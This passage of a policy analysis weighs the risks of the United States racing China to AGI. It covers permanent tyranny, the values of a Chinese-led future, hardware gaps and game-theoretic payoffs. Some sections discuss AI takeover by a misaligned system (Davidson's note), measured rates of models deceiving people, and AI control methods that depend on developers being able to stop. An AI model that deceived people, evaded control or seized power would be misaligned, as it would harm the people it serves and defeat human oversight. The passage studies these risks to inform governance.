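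Both figures include futures in which no state ever dominates the world, which is mostly why they are reassuring, so they don't estimate the risk after a rival victory. If the rival already has AGI and a decisive strategic advantage, the first of the three conditions is largely met, and so is the hardest part of the third. If the chance that the leaders try to make their rule permanent stays at 25%, and they would succeed half the time, the chance of permanent tyranny rises to 12.5%, 40 times the original estimate. The 25% may be too low for a party that already forbids any challenge to its rule.

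In the estimates that 80,000 Hours quotes, Caplan lowers his 5% to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. He did not specify what kind of government that one country would start with, so his method should presumably give a figure above 25% if the country is already a dictatorship.

There are also reasons for a lower estimate. An authoritarian state need not be totalitarian, which 80,000 Hours defines as forcing the whole population into complete subservience. A victor might monopolize politics forever but otherwise leave people mostly alone. The victor's aims might also change. In an online discussion of a Chinese-led future, a commenter called titotal pointed out that China's leaders have radically changed their outlook several times in the last hundred years. Superintelligence would let the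 leaders of the day freeze their values, as the usual reply goes, but they would have to want to, and many rulers have been glad to abandon their predecessors' ideas.

### Delaney's decent but stunted future

That discussion was about *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), an essay by Oscar Delaney, who works in international AI governance. Delaney is not American, and he wondered whether he favoured the United States only because he had more friends there. He tries to imagine a future under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) without assuming beforehand how good or bad it would be. He judges it mainly by how well people's lives would go, and admits that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake will think it considerably worse than he does.

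He first considers the usual objections to the party and finds them weaker over the long run. He calls the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans a tragedy but argues that it would matter little in a future of trillions of people, nearly all of them culturally Han Chinese. One reason he gives is that the state might have assimilated its minorities by then, even if brutally. This may be correct as a sum of welfare, but it implies that a persecution matters less if it succeeds more completely.

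Repression might ease too. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from dissidents, and if small drones could stop any violent attack, the police would have less reason to control what people say and think. Delaney is unsure about this, because authoritarian governments have rarely become less repressive even when secure.

Caplan gives another reason for doubt in *The totalitarian threat*. He estimates that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and argues that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power and used most of it to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of the state. Security would not make a government with that ambition gentler. So Delaney's hope depends on whether the party represses people mainly to protect itself or mainly to remake them, and its record since Mao includes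 both.

He expects superintelligence to make central planning workable for the first time, or at least good enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward. Overall, he tentatively expects the average person to have a fairly high level of welfare.

Survey evidence about life in China today fits that expectation reasonably well. One commenter cited the World Happiness Report, in which people rate their own lives. China scored 5.9, close to South Korea's 6.0 but well below Taiwan's 6.7. Another noted that China came top of a 2023 Ipsos poll, but a third replied that Ipsos had surveyed only people who were online and so had probably missed many of the poorest. But the people surveyed live under a government that still needs their labour and has some reason to fear their anger, and AGI might remove both constraints.

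The second half of the essay is much less favourable to the party. Delaney thinks that the best futures would differ greatly from the present and that people will find them only by continuing to revise their moral views, as earlier generations did about slaves, women and animals. He expects a pluralistic, liberal society to be better at this than one in which a few party leaders hold all the power. He doesn't attribute the difference to Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and does far better on his criteria. A Chinese-led world would therefore be pleasant enough but miss most of what was possible, and so he prefers a US lead. (He also expects a Chinese lead to make misalignment more likely, but that belongs under r.)

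He gives no number, and it isn't obvious what number his argument implies. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100 times as much as a merely pleasant one, and that American victory has a 20% chance of leading to it. If Chinese victory has a 10% chance, v is about 0.52. If it has only a 2% chance, v is about 0.14. These figures are invented, but they show that when an excellent future is worth so much more than a pleasant one, v depends almost entirely on how many times likelier one victor is than the other to reach it.

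Delaney has little evidence about that ratio. When a commenter asked for a source for his claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, he called the claim "more vibes-based". Another commenter mentioned Mohism, a Chinese school of thought that resembles utilitarianism and predates it by more than two thousand years. Owen Cotton-Barratt made the more basic objection that if power is concentrated, what matters is how the few people who hold it decide what to do, and comparing the two countries' intellectual traditions reveals little about that. Delaney says he is fairly confident that a US-led future would be better by his values but quite uncertain by how much. That is enough to conclude that v is below 1, but not whether it is 0.9 or 0.2, and that difference could easily change a decision about racing.

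How wealth is shared might be the most immediate difference for ordinary people. Some participants in the forum thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* expected a nominally communist party to share the proceeds of AGI more equally than American billionaires would. Others replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls welfarism, and that Americans could vote for redistribution if AGI took their jobs. The point about voting seems more important, because once a state no longer needs people's work, those who cannot vote have very little influence over it. But neither country's voters would be choosing on behalf of people elsewhere, including the person who began the thread, who was a citizen of neither.

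### Wei Dai's reply and the survey about hell

Delaney's essay noted that the ethical views he agrees with are more common in the West. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and ethics, replied that the views Delaney would probably find most abhorrent are also more common there, such as the belief that certain acts, or even thoughts, deserve eternal punishment. He also doubted that Western government would survive AGI in its present form. Groups might break away to found space colonies with enormous computing power and their own laws, where no outsider could stop whatever they did.

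Despite his family's history with the party, Wei Dai wrote that he was torn and "may actually slightly prefer a CCP-dominated AI future". That preference would put v slightly above 1 on the scale used here, so keeping China from winning would be worthwhile only if China were more likely to lose control of its AI. He was concerned with the worst outcomes rather than the average one. He reasoned that a free society produces more variety, including in cruelty, and that advanced technology could make a small cruel minority far more dangerous than it is now. He called both futures incredibly risky.

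The part about punishment can be tested, at least roughly. In February 2026, David Althaus contributed results from a survey he had helped run in several countries. One item read, "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". Another asked whether respondents would, if they could, create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such ideas, compared with about 10–14% of Americans, although most people in China are not religious. If that is right, this particular worry counts against a Chinese-led future.

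In the published results of the survey, a quarter of the Chinese respondents thought that at least 10% of people deserved unbearable pain forever. These results used 1,084 of the 2,980 participants, after the researchers removed people who had failed attention checks, admitted to dishonest answers or badly contradicted themselves. Wei Dai suspected that many people had answered at random, because a quarter of the Chinese respondents in one table seemed to believe that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal torment. Althaus explained that this table covered nearly all 2,980 participants.

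Wei Dai answered that if so many more Chinese than American participants had been careless, the ones who passed the checks might be less reliable too. Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, replied that the main measure was designed with this in mind. To meet its definition, a participant had to agree that hell should exist, choose "forever" from 11 possible lengths of punishment, and say that at least 1% of people deserved it. A person clicking at random would rarely do all three. She added that the share who met the definition stayed about the same when her team included the people who had failed the checks.

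Her answer makes it unlikely that the whole result is noise, but it does less to show that the gap between the countries is real. That gap is only a few percentage points and could come from translation, who joins online panels, or how readily people in each country agree with strong statements. The main report, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, gives 11–14% for the United States, Britain and Pakistan on the measure that involves hell, which suggests that the attitude is widespread. The survey removes one of Wei Dai's reasons for preferring China but provides little reason to prefer the United States. It also doesn't weaken his worry about breakaway colonies, because a colony needs only a few founders.

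### Doubts about the home side

Wei Dai's doubts about the West, like the risk of a coup at home, raise v by making a home victory worth less. Suppose a democratic home victory is worth 1 and a rival victory is worth 0.4. If a home victory has an even chance of ending in a dictatorship as bad as the rival's, its average value drops to 0.7, and v rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes seriously a small risk that human-level AGI concentrates the economy so severely that democratic institutions break. A forum post, *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, describes how a leader might take over by steps so ambiguous that most officials find it safest to do nothing. It adds that the record of rich or stable democracies is less reassuring than it looks, since Argentina was among the world's richest countries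 before its coups and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973. Delaney responds to such worries that a risk of losing democracy is better than starting without it. That supports a v below 1, though perhaps not far below.

### Compared with extinction

The comparison depends just as much on how bad extinction would be. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. Killing everyone would prevent all of that history, most of which could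 still happen if 1% of people survived.

If peace is worth 1 and extinction 0, Parfit's view puts even a war that kills 99% of people close to 1, because the survivors can rebuild. A foreign dictatorship would probably kill far fewer, but its value, v, must also be very close to 1 only if people can recover from it. Under a locked-in regime, they might never be free to do anything their rulers disliked.

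The philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar line. In a passage quoted in an older version of the 80,000 Hours profile, he writes that a dystopia must close off almost all of humanity's potential to be an existential catastrophe, for instance by lasting until something else destroys humanity, but it doesn't have to last millions of years. If it ends with all the chances for success intact, he calls it "a dark age in our story".

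One can put both possibilities into v. Let L be the chance that the rival's order becomes permanent and b the value of the world if it does. Suppose, purely for illustration, that rival victory is worth 0.9 if the order eventually gives way to something better. Then

v = 0.9(1 − L) + Lb.

| Value of the permanent order (b) | v if L = 10% | v if L = 50% | v if L = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (comfortable but stunted) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
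| 0 (no better than extinction) | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| −1 (as bad as home victory is good) | 0.71 | −0.05 | −0.81 |

People who put v near 0 out of concern for the long-term future must therefore believe either that lock-in is very likely and about as bad as extinction, or that it is somewhat less likely and much worse. If the chance of lock-in is only 10%, v falls below 0 only if the permanent order is more than eight times as bad as home victory is good.

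80,000 Hours says that permanent totalitarianism might be as bad as extinction or even worse. Most people in the worst dictatorships of the past still wanted to live, which suggests that even permanent oppression of the ordinary kind would have a value somewhat above 0. But their wish to live may have depended partly on hoping for something better. A negative b would probably require deliberate cruelty on a vast scale, which technology might allow. If AI systems or simulated people can suffer, a regime could create any number of them and restart the simulation whenever its control began to slip.

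A motive for making the world that bad is harder to find. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures would come from fanatics and malevolent people, because someone who only wants to conquer has no reason to inflict endless pain. A government that tortures dissidents to stay in power can stop once its power is secure, but one that believes its enemies deserve eternal torment would not want to stop. Concluding that v is negative therefore requires evidence that the rival's leaders, or those who might replace them, hold beliefs of this kind, and not only that they are ruthless.

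### Rule by a person or by an AI

People might survive a permanent loss of control to misaligned AI, and the resulting world might have some value. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI, goes further. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

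He argues that evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life sometimes still does. Developers, by contrast, reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a child. He therefore expects AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than humans do.

But the comparison is between an AI and a human who have each seized power, and neither is likely to be typical. An AI takeover would show that the AI's training had failed, but Davidson thinks the failure might lie mostly in its willingness to accept human control, so it could still have fairly good values. A person who takes over the world is probably unusually self-obsessed, and may be vengeful or sadistic in ways an AI has little reason to be. An AI able to take over would also be very capable, and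 so less likely than a human to ruin the future through stupidity.

Davidson raises two good objections to his own argument. Developers increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward only success, and systems with the resulting goals might fill the future with things of no value to anyone. A dictator might also behave better once nobody was a threat. Replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the forum version of the note, add the more serious objection that an AI that has taken over is much more likely to cause human extinction than a human who has, because many possible goals leave no room for people, whereas almost no capable human wants everyone dead. One commenter added that there is still a chance of change under a human tyrant. Another replied that a tyrant with absolute power might replace most people with AI companions who suited him better, so human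 rule doesn't guarantee survival either.

The extinction objection seems strong enough to reverse Davidson's tentative conclusion in most cases. His confidence in the kindness of AI systems also looks less secure than it did in January 2025. The incident with OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei is what one might expect from training that rewards task success.

Yet his argument matters even to someone who accepts only part of it, because it raises the bottom of the scale, which is the value of a world under misaligned AI. Suppose extinction is worth 0, rival victory 0.5 and home victory 1. If misaligned AI always killed everyone, v would be 0.5. If a world under misaligned AI were instead worth 0.2 on average, rival victory would be 0.3 above the bottom of a scale 0.8 long, so v would be 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. If that world were worth 0.6, v would be negative, because rival victory would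 be worse than misaligned AI, though still much better than extinction.

Davidson is worried about any person or small group seizing control, in any country, so his argument does not clearly favor racing. If that risk lowers the value of a home victory from 1 to 0.6, and misaligned AI is again worth 0.2, v is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

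## What would the rival do if one side held back?

A Chinese victory, however bad, is a reason against restraint only if restraint makes it more likely. That depends on how much q, the chance that China is first, rises when the United States slows down. It also depends on r, since China wins nothing if it loses control of its own AI. Both numbers depend partly on how China's government and companies would respond. The current standings are the natural starting point for estimating them, but aren't enough to determine either one.

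### How far ahead is the United States?

The gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank for most of 2026 and then widened. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Two months later, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came 12th on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. It scored 47, while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, as Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?").

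The gap widened partly because the measurement changed. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions it keeps private. Under the old version, the same Kimi model ranked fourth. Qi, who runs an AI business, finds the new version fairer because it gives more weight to long, independent work. If that is right, the small gaps reported earlier in the year may have understated how far Chinese models trailed in the abilities that matter most for building AGI.

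A lead measured in months is more useful for estimating q than one measured in points. Amodei put the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months and attributes it partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

The gap in hardware is much larger. Huawei runs one of China's biggest AI data centres in Inner Mongolia, with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Huawei Horinger* by the research group Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It expects the Huawei site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

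China cannot quickly make up the difference with its own chips. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Together, these estimates put Nvidia's total computing output at roughly 200 times Huawei's now and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory that year by smuggling in ten times its domestic supply, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

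Chinese developers have more computing power than those figures suggest because they also use American chips, some bought before the export controls and some smuggled. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) put America's total advantage in computing power at about tenfold, which he equated to a lead of one to two years. That is longer than the lead Amodei and Ahmed see in the models themselves, perhaps because distillation and theft let Chinese companies make up some of the difference.

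Washington could give away much of this advantage by letting China buy American chips, and it has already allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there, with conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. So far China has mostly refused the chips, apparently to protect the market for its own.

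### What would slowing down cost?

In his essay, Alexander responds to people who say that safety rules would make America lose the race. He considers the rules that American legislators were debating, which would require large developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities, report what they found and not retaliate against whistleblowers. He estimates that the tests would cost about a thousandth as much as training a large model. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. Outside audits and location checks on chips, which he expects campaigners to ask for next, might add another 1%. The combined 2% would reduce a tenfold advantage to a 9.8-fold one.

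If each tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as Alexander assumes, losing 2% of the advantage shortens the lead by three to six days. Selling China advanced chips freely would shorten it far more. Alexander cites projections that these sales could cut the advantage to about twofold, which on the same assumption leaves a lead of only four to seven months. He complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules also support the sales.

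He adds that safety rules might lengthen the lead. Measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre also make it harder for spies to get into one, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that a company can't keep safety work separate from its other work, so safety work slows every round of development. Alexander meant his 1% to include such delays, but it is a guess by people in the industry, and he expresses it as a share of training costs. A company that must wait two months for test results loses two months even if the tests cost little. His argument is convincing for the mild rules he discusses, but we can learn little from it about a slowdown long enough to give safety researchers much more time.

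For that, we need to compare the length of the delay with America's lead. Suppose that America's lead when AGI comes within reach is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months, and that China keeps the same pace whatever America does. America is then certain to be first if it doesn't delay. Suppose also that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 20% for either side before any delay, and that an American delay reduces only America's risk. The table shows how much the delay must reduce America's risk to be worthwhile.

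| American delay | Chance that China is first (q) | Break-even American risk if v = 0.5 | Break-even American risk if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| 3 months | 25% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| 6 months | 50% | No reduction is enough | 4% |
| 12 months | 100% | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |

A week's delay raises q so little that almost any improvement in safety would justify it. A three-month delay might be worth it, depending on v and on what the researchers could do with the time. A year's delay would be a mistake even if it made American AI perfectly safe, because China would be certain to get there first, and its AI would carry a 20% risk. If the lead could be anything up to 24 months, every delay in the table would raise q by half as much.

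China would probably not keep up its pace if the Americans delayed for longer than their lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up with the frontier may be easier than advancing it, since a follower can distil the leader's models or steal them. They say that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only level five would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. A Chinese company might therefore close most of the gap quickly if the Americans stopped. But once it had caught up, it would have nobody to copy and perhaps a tenth of the Americans' computing power.

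A delay could do more harm for two reasons. First, Qi suspects that the American lead is growing because AI now helps to build better AI. If so, losing a few months just as that process takes off could matter more than losing them earlier. Second, America's hardware advantage may not last. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China might have mastered the machines that print the most advanced chips and America might be short of electricity. Alexander also expects China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s. A halt lasting until 2035 would throw away most of America's hardware advantage, but a pause of a few months in 2027 would not.

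### Is China racing at all?

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that China wasn't yet committed to a race. They quoted the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also saw little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between the leading countries, and that developers were giving away many strong models.

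Alexander thinks China has a different plan, which some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chips, accept models one or two years behind America's in the meantime, and try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. He argues that a government that believed in superintelligence would worry more about that gap, because a rival that reached superintelligence first could make those robots and weapons irrelevant.

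China's refusal of the H200s seems to be stronger evidence of its plans than anything its officials say. A government that expected the next two or three years to decide who rules the world would hardly turn down the chips it most lacks in order to help its own chipmakers. It might if it expected the contest to last into the 2030s, so the refusal is evidence against a sprint to AGI but not against long-term ambition.

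There are signs in the other direction. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Alexander makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, which matters because companies like DeepSeek build the models. The government could also change its mind quickly and without announcing it, although a project on that scale would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see.

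But q can be high even if China isn't racing. A Chinese company that is only trying to keep up with its competitors will still reach AGI eventually, and it will get there first if the Americans stop for long enough. So the evidence that China isn't racing is a good reason to think a short American delay would be safe, but a much weaker reason to think a long one would be.

It also affects what racing would achieve. If an American push provoked China to start, as Rendall and colleagues fear, racing would lower q by less than its supporters expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race could be self-fulfilling in this way. Supporters of racing can reply that China may start anyway once the military value of AI becomes obvious. Nobody knows how likely that is, but an American race is unlikely to reduce the chance.

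### Would China keep control of its AI?

Delaney's essay on a Chinese-led future made him prefer an American lead, and he also expects a Chinese lead to make misalignment more likely. Chinese companies do seem to put less work into safety than the leading American ones, and they publish less about it. In the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* ("x risk" is existential risk), one participant argues, much as Aschenbrenner does, that a larger lead would let the United States use more of its lead time for safety work without needing China's cooperation.

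That is really a claim about p, and it would also apply to China if China had a large lead. But China would probably take the lead only by narrowly overtaking an American industry that could restart at any moment. It would then have little time for safety, which is a reason to expect r to be high even if Chinese developers are as careful as American ones.

The same participant has heard people object to a Chinese victory because it would make an AI takeover more likely (a high r) and, at another time, heard the same people object because of Chinese values (a low v).

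In June 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued the opposite, that China might be more likely to stop a dangerous AI in time. On this argument, the Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it should see an AI that nobody controls as something like an invasion. Its desire to stay in power is therefore a reason to trust it on this point. The party already supervises China's AI companies closely and seems to be planning to put officials in them to watch for AI that resists control. The contributor also cites Chinese court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, and China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips, as signs that China will slow AI down to serve other goals. American companies, by contrast, ignored a widely signed call for a six-month pause in 2023.

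A government willing to stop a dangerous AI can do so only if it learns of the danger. The contributor raises this difficulty, citing Chernobyl. An official who discovers a problem in a prestigious project may prefer to hide it, and an engineer who tells the public may go to prison. A whistleblower in the United States can go to journalists or Congress, while one in China has to report to superiors, who may not want to know.

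Another worry is that Chinese companies, by training their models to evade questions about politics, might teach them to deceive people in general. The contributor looked for evidence of this and found none. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived people in 14.5% of cases, while the two American models did so in 47% and 59%. The American models were small ones from OpenAI, so the result is weak evidence about either country's strongest systems.

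r is probably somewhat higher than p, mainly because Chinese companies do less safety research and because bad news reaches the leaders of an authoritarian state slowly. The party's suspicion of rivals makes the difference smaller than American writers tend to assume. The difference matters only to the extent that China is likely to be first. With q at 25% and v at 0.5, doubling r from 20% to 40% makes restraint worse by only 0.025.

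The United States can also reduce r directly. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so every country has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research in the same way could lower r with little effect on q, as long as it did not also help China build more capable systems.

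### Would China return American restraint?

So far this report has treated China's pace as fixed but unknown to America. But each country's choice may depend on the other's, which makes this a problem for game theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs they think supporters of racing have in mind and revise them in three steps. Katzke and Futerman use their own payoffs. The last column, calculated from the other columns, shows how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice.

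| Payoffs to one country | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No confidence is enough |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No confidence is enough |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | No confidence is enough |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
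| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 11% |

The payoffs in the top row form a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would rather hold back together (3 each) than race together (2 each). But each does better by racing no matter what the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, 2 instead of 0 if the other races), so both race and get 2 each.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that a race would be much more dangerous than its supporters admit, and lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse for both countries but doesn't give either a reason to leave it, because if the other side is certain to race, racing still yields 1 and holding back yields 0.

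This argument depends on the 0, which ranks being left behind below a dangerous race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about that ranking. They mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. The scale used here shows when the ranking would change. Suppose China is certain to race. If America races too, each side has an even chance of winning, and because both rush, the risk of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. If America drops out, China wins but can take more care, and the risk is 20%. Racing is worth 0.3 + 0.3v and dropping out is worth 0.8v, so racing is better only if v is below 0.6. Someone who puts v at 0.8 should prefer that America drop out, even though China is certain to race.

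That example assumes China would use the extra time for safety. If China rushed ahead anyway and the risk stayed at 40%, dropping out would be worth only 0.6v, and racing would be better for any v below 1.

In their next revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is technically true, since a country that is certain the other will hold back gets 3 whether or not it races. But if it has any doubt, racing is still better.

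Holding back becomes the better choice for a country with reasonable confidence in the other only when the paper raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The paper justifies the increase by the benefits of cooperation, such as agreed safety standards and a lower risk of war. The 5 therefore applies to restraint under a working agreement, and not to a country that slows down without one. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the 33% shouldn't be read as an estimate.

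The result is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. In Katzke and Futerman's version, a country gets 10 from mutual restraint but only 2 from racing alone, because racing alone risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Mutual restraint and a race between both countries are each stable, since neither country gains by switching alone. The more both have to lose from a race, the less confident each needs to be that the other will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect inspections could be enough.

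Whether the real situation is a trust dilemma depends on how a government compares winning alone with nobody winning. Let m be the value it places on both sides holding back. Racing alone is worth 1 − p, so the government prefers mutual restraint only if p is greater than 1 − m. The states in Katzke and Futerman's model want only to survive, so for them m is 1, and any risk is enough to make them prefer mutual restraint. A government that also wants the power and wealth that come with winning might put m at 0.8, and would then prefer to race alone unless p was above 20%.

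Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins suggests a low m, and his belief that a strong president is enough of a guardrail suggests a low p. A government with those beliefs thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and better inspections would not change its mind. Restraint will hold only if both governments see the danger and each knows that the other does.

Inspections, sabotage and treaties would all reduce q by making it harder for China to pull ahead in secret while America waits. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to check than military AI in general, because its data centres would be very large and separate from ordinary uses of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would have each country threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such threats to slow progress at best, since algorithms improve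 without large data centres, and they worry that an attack on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues cite several proposals from 2026, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* and William MacAskill's global convention to govern the intelligence explosion. If such an agreement held, q would hardly rise as the slowdown lengthened, and the one-year delay that was disastrous in the earlier table could become acceptable. Better algorithms would still make cheating easier over time.

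The payoff tables also wrongly treat the two countries as identical. If both stopped today, America would keep the better models and perhaps ten times the computing power. China would be agreeing to stay behind, so mutual restraint is probably worth less to it. This may help explain why Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan, which paired a slowdown with tighter chip controls, as a Cold War script. The controls lengthen America's lead, so America would lose less by slowing down alone, but they also give China less reason to slow down with it.

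## How much does racing add to the risk of misaligned catastrophe?

A state that slows down gives up part of its lead and should get safer AI in return. The gain in safety is the difference between p under racing and p under restraint. In the earlier example, racing cut the rival's chance of being first from 30% to 10%, and restraint carried a 10% risk of catastrophe. With v at 0.5, racing was worthwhile only if it added less than 9.5 percentage points to that risk. With v at 0.8, the limit was 3.7 points. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether racing adds two points or twenty, and someone can be quite sure that AI is dangerous without knowing which is closer to the truth.

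### How haste could make AI less safe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each developer's safety range extends up to the most capable AI it could build or use safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built or used. Nothing terrible happens while the frontier stays inside the range. Safety research extends the range, ordinary AI research pushes the frontier outward, and developers use tests and forecasts to estimate how close the frontier is to the edge of the range. When it gets too close, someone has to hold it back, and Carlsmith calls the ability to do so capability restraint.

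A racing developer gives up much of its ability to stop, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research is then of little use. Many researchers try to find out whether a system is dangerous, for example by testing whether it deceives people or by looking for hidden goals. A developer that will release the system whatever they find gains little from their work. Others work on AI control, which means getting useful work out of a possibly misaligned system while preventing it from doing harm. Most of them admit that their methods will work only up to some level of capability, so their work also depends on someone being able to stop at that level.

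A safety test can greatly reduce risk if the developer is able to delay launch when a system fails. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a developer thinks its new system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk. If it launches regardless, the risk is 42.5%. If it launches only after the system passes a test, the risk is 18%, because most of the dangerous systems fail, but it must then hold back more than two times in five. The test more than halves the risk in this case even though it is weak and can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

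Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, for simplicity, that racing doubles the speed of development. Safety researchers then have half as long to study each generation of AI, or use it in their work, before the next one replaces it.

Some supporters of racing reply that slowing AI down also slows alignment research, because researchers need the most capable systems, both to study and as assistants. They may well be right that researchers need these systems. But safety depends on how much researchers learn from each generation before the next one arrives, and a slower pace gives them more time to learn. The reply works only if better AI does safety research so quickly that a few extra months hardly matter, and even then somebody would have to assign the AI to that research.

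Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers in a race to put most of their people and AI systems to work on building more capable AI and fending off rivals. If the pace of development doubles and the share of labour devoted to safety halves, each generation of AI gets a quarter of the safety work it would otherwise have had.

At least one company has moved resources away from safety. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on superintelligence alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that OpenAI broke the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. But Anthropic is now transferring a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Both companies had strong competitors, so competition doesn't fully determine how a company divides its staff.

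Racers also have a reason to keep secrets, since a rival can copy a good idea. Secrecy makes it harder for voters and legislators to supervise developers, and it can stop developers from learning from one another's mistakes. Amodei's theory of how Anthropic makes the whole industry safer depends on the company publishing its safety methods so that others can adopt them. When a recruit says that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. It does counteract the pressure to cut corners, though presumably less so between two governments, which don't compete for the same recruits and customers the way two companies in San Francisco do.

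Rendall and colleagues also worry about what racing states would want AI for. States that seek power are likely to commission the most powerful systems, and states that don't may lose influence to them. Developers would then train more of their best systems to outwit an enemy and to keep working under attack, skills that seem particularly dangerous in a misaligned AI.

Only part of this pressure comes from the rivalry with China. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he wrote in his September essay that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. If the US government stopped trying to beat China but left its companies alone, most of the haste would remain. To find out what racing adds to p, we therefore have to compare a government that urges its companies on with one that holds them all back.

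### When the fear of losing creates the danger

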